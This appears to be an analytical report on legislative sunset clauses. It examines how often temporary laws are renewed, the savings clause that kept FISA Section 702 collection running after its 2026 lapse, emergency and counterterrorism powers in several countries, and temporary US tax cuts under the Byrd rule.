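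Renewal is much less common in some other settings. A study of Israel's parliament, described on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog (2017), found that most of the temporary laws it covered had expired. Such laws rose from 3.5 per cent of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.4 per cent in the nineteenth. Drafters should therefore be wary of borrowing a renewal rate from another country or kind of law.

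An average rate can also hide large differences between powers. Suppose half of a group of powers have a 99 per cent chance of renewal at each date and the other half have 81 per cent. The average at the first expiry is 90 per cent, as before, but the average life is now about 263 years instead of 50, because the powers with the higher chance last so long. A single power's chance of renewal may also rise over time as the power gains staff and allies.

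### What review comes first

A deadline forces a decision without forcing anyone to look at evidence. Gersen cites a US tax credit for employers who hired from certain groups, which Congress extended and made permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. A drafter can require a review before the vote and specify what it must cover. For instance, when Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, it told the attorney general to study the ban's effect on violent crime and drug trafficking.

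Baugus and Bose describe some states that review every statutory agency on a fixed schedule and others that cover only licensing and regulatory boards or a selected list. Elsewhere the legislature chooses what to review each time, which makes it easier for a well-connected agency to escape. The body under review also should not control the timing. It gains from delay if the power continues when a report is missing, but has a strong reason to finish on time if the power lapses.

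Even a careful review can mislead, because people respond differently to a law that may soon end. Gersen points out that they may rush to claim a temporary benefit, making it look more effective than a permanent one would be, or put off costly changes if they expect a rule to lapse, making the rule look less effective. Legislators who trust the results could extend the wrong laws. Temporary laws work better as experiments when the missing information comes from something other than the law's own results, such as scientific research that will mature before the law expires.

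### What may outlive the expiry

A savings clause keeps orders or programmes in effect after the law behind them has expired. The Bankruptcy Act of 1800, for example, let commissions that had already begun dealing with a bankrupt's affairs finish their work. Without that provision, expiry could have stranded creditors halfway through a case. The prospect of such disruption is an argument for renewal, so a narrow savings clause can make it easier to let a law end.

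A broad savings clause defeats the purpose of a sunset. If it keeps every existing order valid until someone revokes it, officials can issue many long-lasting orders just before the deadline. A safer clause lists the matters that may continue, bars new orders and sets its own final date.

Suber describes a logical puzzle in which a statute makes every word of itself void on a certain day. The sentence ordering the expiry becomes void too, so it is unclear what anyone could cite to prove that the statute has ended. Lawyers ignore this problem in practice, but a drafter can avoid it by exempting the expiry sentence or placing it in a different law.

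### Why a legislature cannot bind its successors

A legislature can usually amend or repeal an ordinary statute, including one with an end date. Gersen quotes two political scientists, John Ferejohn and Barry Weingast, who observe that a legislature can stop a future majority from overturning its wishes only through a constitutional amendment. Some legal scholars think legislatures should have more freedom to bind their successors, but a drafter cannot count on courts to agree.

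This limit weakens caps on renewals and special-majority requirements most. If an ordinary statute allows only two renewals, a later legislature can pass another statute that allows a third. If the statute requires a 60 per cent vote for renewal, a simple majority can first remove the requirement and then renew the power. South Africa's threshold for states of emergency is stronger because it is in the constitution. The 2021 bill would have put the same number in an ordinary statute, which a later parliament could amend.

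An end date that applies by default is fairly hard to remove, because abolishing it takes a new law. Supporters of the power need roughly as many votes to abolish the date as to renew the power. However, they can choose when to act, and may remove the date years before it arrives, while they still have a majority.

Putting the clause in a constitution makes it harder to remove, but courts may object to temporary rules there. In 1910 Missouri citizens proposed a constitutional amendment with a new map of state senate districts, which would last until a map based on the 1920 census replaced it. The state's supreme court kept the proposal off the ballot because it considered something so temporary to be ordinary legislation. Suber reads the decision narrowly, as a ruling against short-lived amendments on very specific matters.

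### Do repeated deadlines help?

Gersen's case for temporary laws rests largely on information. Legislators who have to decide again can use evidence that was missing the first time, much as venture capitalists release money in stages so they can abandon a failing company. By then, some of the fear that followed a disaster may also have faded. Lobbyists who will need the legislature's help again have a reason to be honest, since legislators can punish them for misleading claims. These benefits are largest when the first decision is likely to be wrong. If it is probably right, a second vote mostly adds work and gives opponents another chance to defeat a good law.

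Temporary laws also shift power from the executive to the legislature. An agency with a permanent mandate may drift from what lawmakers intended, and an expiry date sends the mandate back to the legislature for review. By then, however, the legislature may disagree with the one that wrote the law. Gersen expects more temporary laws when different parties control the two branches, because the risk of drift is then greater. Expiry dates also take up later lawmakers' time. In 1992, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs.

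Sofia Ranchordás's book on sunset clauses, summarised in I-CONnect's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation*, examines how legislators can test rules on a small scale for a fixed period, and how this fits with principles such as legal certainty. *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses* (Kouroutakis, 2020) argues that when one institution transfers authority to another, an end date allows a full evaluation of the transfer and limits the scope for abuse. It can also prompt an institution to act if it holds exclusive authority but has not used it.

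Critics doubt that these benefits appear in practice. Legal scholar Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Underhill and Ayres cite a survey of states with sunset laws, which found that 12 had stopped their reviews because of intensive lobbying, low public participation, cost and disappointing results. Each deadline also lets legislators extract concessions from groups that would lose from expiry, a problem that recurs with temporary tax breaks.

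Gersen replies that neither temporary nor permanent laws always take more work to pass and maintain. A permanent law has to be enacted only once, but its supporters may have to defend it against repeal every year. The effect on lobbying is also uncertain. A temporary law is worth less to an interest group, so each group should spend less to win it, but the lower price may attract smaller groups that could not have afforded to lobby for a permanent law.

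Congressional gridlock is a reason both for and against sunset clauses. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make important statutes expire regularly, because Congress otherwise leaves them unrevised for decades while agencies stretch them to fit new problems. But if Congress is too divided to update a law, it may also be too divided to renew it, and a useful law could expire without anyone deciding that it should.

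A sunset may also help a bad law to pass. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009 and found that 13 per cent of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5 per cent of permanent ones. That gap could partly reflect the kinds of bills that carry time limits, so Underhill and Ayres tested the effect of the clause itself. They showed 1,639 American adults a proposed law on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid. The law had no sunset, an ordinary one or one that depended on an evaluation, and it was liberal, conservative or neutral.

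In a survey taken in late 2019, sunset clauses did not raise support for laws overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Donald Trump was president at the time, and the pattern might not hold under a Democrat. Still, it suggests that an end date can win over some opponents, who may be giving up more than they realise. If a five-year law has a 90 per cent chance of renewal, anyone who supports it because they expect it to expire will probably be wrong.

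## Emergency and surveillance laws that come up for renewal

Legislatures often put end dates on the powers they grant after an attack or during a crisis, when they have little time to judge how far those powers should go. These powers are harder to end than most. The agency that uses such a power usually holds most of the evidence on whether it works and keeps much of it secret, and legislators fear being blamed if they let a power lapse and an attack follows.

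### Section 702 and its lapse

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviewed the government's procedures and could approve collection under them for up to a year, but no judge approved individual targets. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collected Americans' messages to and from those targets, which the FBI could search without a warrant. Most of the dispute over renewal concerned those searches.

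Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) replaced a temporary law. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts that the Bush administration began collecting communications outside FISA after the attacks of September 2001. After the programme came to light in 2005, the administration sought court approval and then asked Congress for looser rules. Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007 to last 180 days, let it expire in February 2008, and enacted Section 702 that July, also with an end date. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time with a new end date.

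The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. Republican defections in the House defeated five-year and 18-month extensions, so Congress extended the section for ten days. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that the House then passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191, but its leaders had won votes by promising to attach a ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate's majority leader said the ban would not pass the Senate. On 30 April, hours before the new deadline, Congress extended the section again, to 12 June.

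By early June, a three-year deal to renew Section 702 with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement seemed within reach. Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported the programme refused to renew it while he remained the pick, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198. *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms* (McKinnon, 2026) puts the number of conservatives who voted against it at 19. Members left for a recess, and Section 702 expired the next day. This was its first real lapse, and the dispute over Pulte's appointment contributed as much as views on the surveillance power itself.

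### How collection outlived the law

Collection continued without interruption. The 2008 law that created Section 702 contains a savings clause, which the campaign group Demand Progress identifies as section 404(b). The clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued in effect until its own expiry date. The repeal therefore removed only the government's power to obtain new approvals.

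The surveillance court had given the programme a new approval lasting until March 2027, according to three people cited in April by Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates the approval to 17 March 2026, less than three months before the repeal, so the agencies can keep collecting for just over nine months after the law's expiry. An approval on the last day before the repeal could have given them almost a full year. The agencies can apparently also keep adding targets, because the court approves procedures rather than named people.

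The companies have to keep cooperating too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the directives they received before the repeal stay in force, as does their protection from lawsuits for obeying them. The court can still supervise the programme and hold a company in contempt for ignoring an order to comply, which can cost the company $250,000 a day.

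In an earlier case, Yahoo resisted a directive issued under the Protect America Act, and the law expired before the court had ruled. In 2008 the court decided that the directive had survived the expiry and ordered Yahoo to comply. Congress later strengthened the wording of the savings clause, according to the Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement and had an interest in showing that a lapse would be harmless. But Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, told News From The States that continued collection was "not a certainty" and predicted litigation. Nobody had tested the clause's current wording in court by July, but the earlier ruling makes a successful challenge unlikely.

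The savings clause also changed both sides' incentives at the deadline. Before the lapse, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that about 65 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the programme. A month later Congress had moved on to other business, partly because collection was continuing, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Opponents could block renewal in June without taking responsibility for a halt in collection, but supporters had little reason to concede a warrant requirement, since they would lose nothing until March.

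Congress had still not restored Section 702 in early December 2026. If it does nothing by 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could not get orders for anywhere near 350,000 people. The president might still look for another legal basis. In June, Grassley and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an order kept export controls in force in 2001. For now, Section 702 counts as carried over.

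### The Patriot Act powers that lapsed in 2020

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept an end date on the other two, a broad power to demand business records and the "roving" wiretap, which follows a target who keeps changing phones. Congress renewed these two together with a 2004 provision on "lone wolf" suspects, foreigners the government could not tie to any terrorist group.

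Three US counterterrorism surveillance powers lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal days earlier, and the Senate passed an amended version in May. Trump then threatened a veto, support in the House collapsed, and the bill was never enacted. The powers remain lapsed more than six years later, a rare case of Congress letting a counterterrorism power expire without soon restoring it.

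The Patriot Act's savings clause is a large exception to the expiry. It lets the government keep using the old powers in any investigation that began before the expiry date, and for any offence that began or took place before then. An investigation of a foreign spy service or terrorist group can stay open for decades, whereas approvals under Section 702 run out after a year at most. The government also kept other ways to obtain records, including grand jury subpoenas and a narrower business-records power that dates from 1998.

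So the powers ended for new investigations but remained available for existing ones. They were also less valuable to the government than Section 702. The government said it had never used the lone-wolf provision, and in 2019 the National Security Agency had shut down its programme for collecting phone records under the business-records power. This fits the expectation that governments fight hardest for the powers they use most, and it is a reason not to treat the 2020 lapse as a precedent for Section 702.

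### Emergencies that the president renews alone

In the 1970s the United States was still formally in four national emergencies, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end this. The Act cancelled the powers that rested on the old declarations and put an annual expiry date on new declarations. It also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a simple majority in both chambers, without the president's signature.

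That safeguard lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, that Congress cannot undo executive action through a resolution that bypasses the president. In 1985 Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Opponents therefore need two thirds of the votes in both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

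In 2019 Congress tried to end a national emergency but could not override the president's veto. Trump had declared the emergency to pay for a border wall after legislators refused him the full amount. The House voted by 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favour. After Trump vetoed the resolution, the House voted by 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

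The yearly expiry has done little to make up for Congress's lost veto, since the president can renew an emergency by publishing a notice. Roughly 50 emergencies were in force in early 2026. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every later president has renewed it. Most of the others support economic sanctions and do not amount to rule by decree. Sanctions against a hostile government may well need to last for decades, but Congress could authorise them directly, which would be better than maintaining them under a law written for emergencies.

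The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end. Congress almost entirely ignored this duty for more than forty years. An emergency continues even if Congress skips the review, so the review has had even less force than the annual notice.

### Britain, France, India and Canada

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in two days, allowing the police to hold suspects for up to seven days and ministers to exclude people from Great Britain. The Act was to last six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and voted every year in between on whether to renew it. Members could accept or reject the renewal order but could not amend it. In 1983 an official review by Earl Jellicoe recommended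 removing "temporary" from the title. Ministers let the exclusion power lapse in 1998, but the Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the rest permanent.

Britain's later power to hold terrorism suspects for 28 days without charge did expire. Parliament raised the limit from 14 days in 2006 and required an annual vote to keep it at 28. A new coalition government decided not to seek renewal, and the limit returned to 14 days in January 2011. Police had not held anyone for longer than 14 days since 2007. It was also easier for ministers to let this power lapse than most others, because police could still detain suspects for up to 14 days.

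France declared a state of emergency during the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Macron signed a law that wrote its main powers into ordinary law. Police could still search homes, and officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones. However, a judge now had to approve each search, and officials could confine a suspect to a municipality but no longer to a house. Parliament also set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, but extended them for seven months and then made them permanent in July 2021.

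India's Terrorist and Disruptive Activities (Prevention) Act, known as TADA, took effect in 1985 with a two-year limit. It made confessions to senior police officers admissible in court, which ordinary Indian law does not allow. Police arrested more than 76,000 people under it, and courts convicted fewer than 2 per cent of them. In 1995 the National Human Rights Commission urged members of parliament not to renew the Act, and the government let it lapse that May. But its savings clause allowed existing cases to continue. In 2007 a special court used the Act to sentence Yakub Memon to death for his part in the Bombay bombings of 1993, and India executed him in 2015, twenty years after the law had expired. Parliament had by then restored similar powers, first in a 2002 terrorism law with a three-year limit. Another government repealed that law in 2004 but moved many of its provisions into a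 permanent statute.

Canada put a five-year limit on two of the powers it created after the September 2001 attacks. Preventive arrest let the police detain someone to stop a terrorist act, and investigative hearings let a judge compel a witness to answer questions. Extending them required a resolution of both houses of Parliament. Committees in both houses had recommended an extension, but in February 2007 the opposition parties defeated the minority government's resolution in the House of Commons by 159 votes to 124. The Liberals, who had introduced the powers when in office, voted against keeping them. The police had never used preventive arrest, and prosecutors had sought only one investigative hearing. Parliament brought both powers back in April 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing, with a new five-year limit.

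| Power | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US Section 702 | Renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024; carried over since June 2026 |
| 14 Patriot Act provisions | Made permanent in 2006 |
| Three US powers that lapsed in 2020 | Renewed several times; then ended for new investigations and carried over for old ones |
| US emergency over Iran | Renewed every year since 1979 |
| UK temporary terrorism acts | Renewed from 1975; mostly made permanent in 2000 |
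| UK 28-day detention | Ended in 2011 |
| French state of emergency | Renewed six times; main powers carried over in 2017 and made permanent in 2021 |
| India's TADA | Renewed until 1995; then ended for new offences and carried over for old ones; similar powers enacted in 2002 |
| Canada's arrest and hearing powers | Ended in 2007; enacted again in 2013 |

British 28-day detention is the only power in the table that ended without an exception and did not return. The table lists well-known cases, not a random sample, so it cannot supply a base rate. The cases do suggest that a power's expiry date is too early to judge whether the expiry was binding. Canada's lapse looked binding for six years and India's for more than six, until new attacks increased political support for restoring the powers.

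### Do the deadlines produce a real review?

Legal scholars disagree about whether these sunsets make legislators reconsider the laws. Emily Berman's *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) argues that they rarely have done so in the United States. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), by Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, is similarly sceptical and calls for end dates to come with a proper review. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) finds a more mixed record.

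Later events in Australia suggest that even a good review may not be enough to end a law. In 2005 its parliament introduced control orders, which restrict the movements and contacts of people whom no court has convicted, and set the power to issue them to expire after ten years. Bret Walker, the country's first independent monitor of national security laws, reviewed the power in 2012 and recommended repealing it. By 2014 the government was worried about Australians fighting in Syria and Iraq, and parliament extended the power instead, as it has several times since.

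The best evidence for defenders of sunset clauses is that Congress has repeatedly changed surveillance laws when renewing them. The Congressional Research Service describes reauthorisation as the main way Congress has amended Section 702. The 2018 renewal required the government to adopt rules for searching the collected data. The 2024 renewal required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for Americans, and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. CyberScoop reported that backers of the 2024 law count 56 changes.

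Renewal can also give legislators better information for the next renewal. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit some of the FBI's powers. The first audits, published in 2007, found widespread misuse of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval. In 2015, when the business-records power was about to expire again, Congress used the renewal to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, probably the largest cut to American surveillance powers since the 1970s.

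It is hard to say how much of this was due to the end dates. Congress had renewed the power behind the phone-records programme in 2010 and 2011, when most of the public and many legislators did not know that the programme existed. It became controversial because Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked a court order in 2013. Congress would probably have renewed the power again without the leak, but the deadline also mattered, because the programme's supporters could otherwise have blocked reform by refusing to schedule a vote. The Senate's leader wanted to renew the power unchanged in 2015, and gave way only after it had lapsed for a day.

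FBI searches for Americans' communications under Section 702 also fell, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. More than half the drop came before Congress passed the 2024 renewal law, which largely wrote the bureau's existing approval procedures into statute. The bureau may have tightened those procedures partly because it knew renewal was coming. If so, the deadline had an effect that the text of the law does not show.

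The figures may also miss some searches. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court found serious problems with the tools agencies use to filter the data. The Brennan Center for Justice argues that abuses involving such tools are probably going undetected. On the good done by the 2024 law, Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the centre's national security programme, said, "I don't think we know".

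Legislators can use a deadline to demand information, but they may not get it. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Senator Ron Wyden agreed to the second short extension only after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to press for publication of the March court opinion. Their letter asked for its release within 15 days. The administration missed that date and then a legal deadline of 13 September. The opinion was still secret in December, so Congress has been debating renewal without a public account of the court's findings.

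Renewal can also expand a power. When Congress renewed surveillance powers in 2024, it allowed the collection of intelligence on the international drug trade and extended the duty to assist to many businesses with access to communications equipment. Because a renewal bill must pass by a certain date, it gives anyone seeking an amendment, including the agencies, an opportunity to attach it.

On balance, the record supports Ip more than a blanket dismissal. The deadlines have forced votes supporters of these powers would have preferred to avoid, and some of those votes led to real limits. But the useful reviews depended on someone bringing new information from outside the agency, whether an inspector general, a court or a leaker. Without such information, legislators mostly renewed the existing powers.

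### When renewal becomes a habit

Congress has faced eight expiry dates for Section 702, and its handling of them has become more hurried.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed for five years; President Obama signed the bill a day early |
| 31 December 2017 | Added 19 days in a stopgap spending law |
| 19 January 2018 | Renewed for almost six years; Trump signed on the expiry date |
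| 31 December 2023 | Added less than four months in the annual defence bill |
| 19 April 2024 | Renewed for two years; the Senate voted just after midnight |
| 20 April 2026 | Added ten days |
| 30 April 2026 | Added about six weeks, hours before the deadline |
| 12 June 2026 | Let the section lapse |

Congress renewed the section at seven of its eight expiry dates, or 88 per cent. Four of those seven renewals were short extensions that postponed a decision without reviewing anything. If each short extension counts as part of the decision it postponed, Congress renewed the section three times out of four. The terms of the full renewals have shrunk from almost six years to two. Short terms have mostly produced more deadlines here, although they are supposed to give legislators more chances to review a power. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026)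 called the process a "perennial ritual".

Congress also renewed the expiring Patriot Act powers several times. In December 2009 it put an extension in a military spending law. In May 2011 it passed a four-year renewal only hours before the midnight deadline, and Obama, who was in France, authorised a machine in Washington to sign it with minutes left. Congress put the last extension, in November 2019, in a stopgap bill to keep the government open.

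Attaching a surveillance renewal to a defense or government funding bill makes it very hard to defeat. A legislator who objects to the surveillance has to vote against soldiers' pay or risk a government shutdown, and usually cannot offer an amendment. The sunset still forces supporters to win a vote, but that vote is mainly about military or government funding.

Supporters of Section 702 hoped to do this again in late 2026. Democrats had won both chambers in the November midterms, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. Some senior Democrats also wanted to act early. Jim Himes, in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that "a very different 702" would emerge if Congress waited until 2027. *Establishment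 Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden opposed any renewal in the old Congress without major reforms. On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. By 18 November, with four months of authorised collection left, negotiators from the two chambers had not decided whether to include it.

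## Temporary taxes and who gains from an end date

Tax cuts often get an end date because it makes them look cheaper and lets them pass with fewer votes, whereas surveillance powers usually get one because someone distrusts them. A tax cut's sponsors may fully expect a later Congress to remove the end date. *Sunsets in the Tax Code* (Orszag and Gale, 2003) says tax sunsets traditionally applied to relatively minor provisions, until Congress put one on the huge tax cut of 2001.

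### The Byrd rule and the ten-year window

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. A reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill, needs only a simple majority because the law limits debate on it to 20 hours. In return, the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, restricts what the bill can contain by letting any senator object to "extraneous" provisions. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The Senate adopted the rule temporarily in 1985 and 1986, extended it several times and made it permanent in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2020).

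Under one of the rule's tests, a provision is extraneous if it would increase the deficit in any year after the period that the budget resolution covers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order Limiting the Contents of Reconciliation Legislation* explains. This period, called the budget window, usually lasts ten years for a large tax bill. The Senate applies the test to the net effect of each title, or main division, of the bill. The budget resolution also limits the bill's total cost within the window.

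An end date helps with both limits. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and nothing else in the bill raises money.

| | Ends after eight years | No end date |
|---|---|---|
| Official cost over the ten-year window | $800 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Added to the deficit in year 11 | Nothing | $100 billion |
| Meets the Byrd rule's test for later years | Yes | No |
| Real cost over 20 years if Congress keeps renewing it | $2,000 billion | $2,000 billion |

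Some scholars think these end dates encourage restraint. Official estimates of a permanent tax cut leave out costs after the first ten years. Congress has to vote again to extend a temporary cut, and it then sees the cost of the next period. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that Congress enforces its own budget rules and can change how it counts a renewal. The Senate changed how it counted renewals in 2025.

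### What happened to the Bush and Trump tax cuts

President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut was due to expire in full at the end of 2010. The law reduced the tax on large estates in stages, eliminated it for 2010, and restored it in 2011. Hardly anyone wanted that as a lasting policy, and the House voted to remove the end date less than a year after the law passed.

In 2003 a few centrist senators refused to accept a second tax cut costing more than $350 billion. Republican leaders fit larger cuts under that limit by having them expire on different dates. For example, a bigger child credit was to last until the end of 2004, and lower rates on dividends and capital gains until 2009.

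Congress extended most of both laws for two years in December 2010. When the cuts were next due to expire, at the end of 2012, President Obama had just won re-election on a promise to raise taxes on high incomes. If nobody acted, taxes would rise for almost everyone, so Republicans had a strong reason to settle. The law Congress passed on 1 January 2013 made the cuts permanent for most people but let the top rate return to 39.6 per cent on incomes above $400,000, or $450,000 for couples. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, estimated that 82 per cent of the cuts, measured by cost, became permanent. The whole law, which included other tax relief, added almost $4 trillion to projected deficits over ten years.

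The 2017 tax law followed the same pattern, cutting the corporate tax rate permanently but setting 23 sections that lowered individual income taxes to expire in December 2025. Underhill and Ayres report an official projected cost of $1.5 trillion over ten years, about a third less than the $2.2 trillion projected without the end dates. The end dates also helped the corporate cut pass the Byrd rule, because once the individual cuts had ended, permanent tax increases in the same title, such as a slower inflation adjustment for tax brackets, could offset the cost of the corporate cut.

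In July 2025 Congress made all the main individual cuts permanent, including the lower rates, the larger standard deduction and a deduction for business owners who pay tax through their personal returns. It also created temporary breaks, such as deductions for tips and overtime pay that end after 2028.

### The baseline dispute

A permanent extension of the 2017 tax cuts should have failed the Byrd rule, because it would add to the deficit every year after the budget window. Senate Republicans got around this by changing the baseline, the forecast against which estimators measure a bill's cost. They switched from a current-law baseline, which assumes that expiring tax cuts end on schedule, to a current-policy baseline, which assumes that they continue. Under the new baseline, extending the cuts counted as costing nothing.

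Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, claimed the authority to choose the current-policy baseline, and the Senate backed him 53 to 47. The bill's tax provisions cost about $4.5 trillion over ten years when measured against current law, but only about $0.7 trillion against current policy. The $3.8 trillion difference is roughly the cost of continuing the expiring cuts.

Republicans had a reasonable argument about consistency. Kysar notes that estimators already assume that spending programmes costing more than $50 million a year will continue past their end dates, but that temporary tax cuts will stop. The Obama White House had also used a current-policy comparison in 2013, when it presented that year's tax law as raising more than $600 billion compared with continuing all the Bush cuts.

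But the 2017 law had looked cheaper because estimators counted the cost of its temporary provisions only until their end dates. Ignoring those dates at renewal keeps much of the cost out of every official estimate. In the example above, a cut of $100 billion a year would count as $800 billion when it passed and as nothing when Congress made it permanent. This removes the restraint that defenders of temporary tax cuts hoped for. Kysar had already argued after the 2017 law, in *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process*, that pressure to pass tax bills was doing lasting damage to the budget process.

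### Tax extenders

Since the 1970s Congress has also kept a collection of narrower tax breaks, known as extenders, which it renews together every year or two. *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014) puts their number at more than fifty. The best known, a credit for companies' research spending, began in 1981. Congress usually renewed it for about a year at a time and made it permanent only in December 2015.

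Extenders have a reputation for never expiring. One tax expert compared them to a herd of cattle from which hardly any animal is separated, and a 2003 report found that only one had expired in 25 years. Counts in Kysar's article suggest that expiry later became more common. Congress renewed 30 of the 41 extenders due to expire in 2007 (73 per cent), and the other 11 either expired or became permanent. Of the 21 due to expire in 2008, five did so. These counts give every provision equal weight, so they do not show whether Congress dropped anything valuable.

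Congress often restores expired tax breaks retroactively, so even a lapse may not last. When it restores a research credit this way, companies receive the credit for research they did while the law offered none. The credit can have encouraged that research only if the companies expected Congress to renew it despite the end date.

### Health insurance credits that did expire

In 2021 Democrats increased the tax credits that help people buy private health insurance through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. They later extended the increase to the end of 2025. By then Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, and Democrats forced a 43-day government shutdown to try to save the enhanced credits. WHYY's *The Senate voted down dueling health proposals* points out that Republicans could blame Democrats for making them temporary.

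A majority in each chamber voted to keep the credits. Axios' *Senate rejects rival Obamacare bills* (2025) reports that a three-year extension won 51 votes to 48 in the Senate in December 2025, with four Republicans in favor, but needed 60. In January, after the credits lapsed, the House voted 230 to 196 to revive them, according to WHYY's *U.S. House passes bill to extend health care subsidies* (2026). The Fiscal Times' *House Passes 3-Year Extension of Obamacare Subsidies* (2026) cites an official estimate that the bill would cost about $80.6 billion and give 4 million more people insurance in 2028. Senate talks on a two-year compromise collapsed in early February. If the credits had been permanent, the same votes would have left them in place.

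KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) found that the number of people with marketplace coverage fell from 21.8 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later. Average premium payments, after tax credits, rose by 58 per cent for those who signed up. Enrolment fell by about a third in Ohio and Oklahoma but rose by 14 per cent in New Mexico, the only state to replace the lost federal money in full. This suggests that the credits' expiry caused much of the decline elsewhere.

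The enhanced credits therefore ended as a federal policy, though the smaller credits from before 2021 remain and New Mexico continued the enhancement with its own money. The lapse may not be final. National Journal's *House Dems look to repeal Medicaid cuts, restore Obamacare subsidies* (2026) reported in September that House Democrats planned to restore the enhanced credits in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Armour and Seitz (2026), in *Democrats’ Election Rout Is Poised To Dramatically Reorder Federal Health Policy*, note that President Trump can still veto a bill. Congress had not restored the credits by early December 2026.

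### Why legislators choose an end date

Budget rules are enough to explain why many tax cuts have end dates. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that legislators use sunsets to get around budget limits and enact what is really permanent law. Other theories concern what else legislators gain from sunsets.

Kysar argues that putting an end date on a tax break lets legislators collect campaign contributions from the same interest groups repeatedly. Because expiry needs no vote, it is a more believable threat than the repeal of a permanent tax break. Limits on campaign contributions strengthen the incentive, since a group that cannot legally give a large sum once can give smaller sums before every renewal. Lobbyists benefit too. One described telling clients they would be lucky to get even a six-month extension, then getting them a year, after which "your client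 thinks you're a hero and they sign on for another year".

Kysar's evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. A member of Congress, asked why extenders were not permanent, reportedly answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" When Obama proposed making the research credit permanent, Senate Republicans asked for another extension instead. Both stories fit the theory, but a one-year renewal also has a much lower official cost than a permanent credit, so budget rules could also lead Congress to prefer short extensions. The theory does not easily explain why Congress made the research credit permanent in 2015, giving up a regular chance to collect contributions from its supporters. A better test would be whether contributions from the affected companies rise before each expiry date and fall once a break becomes permanent.

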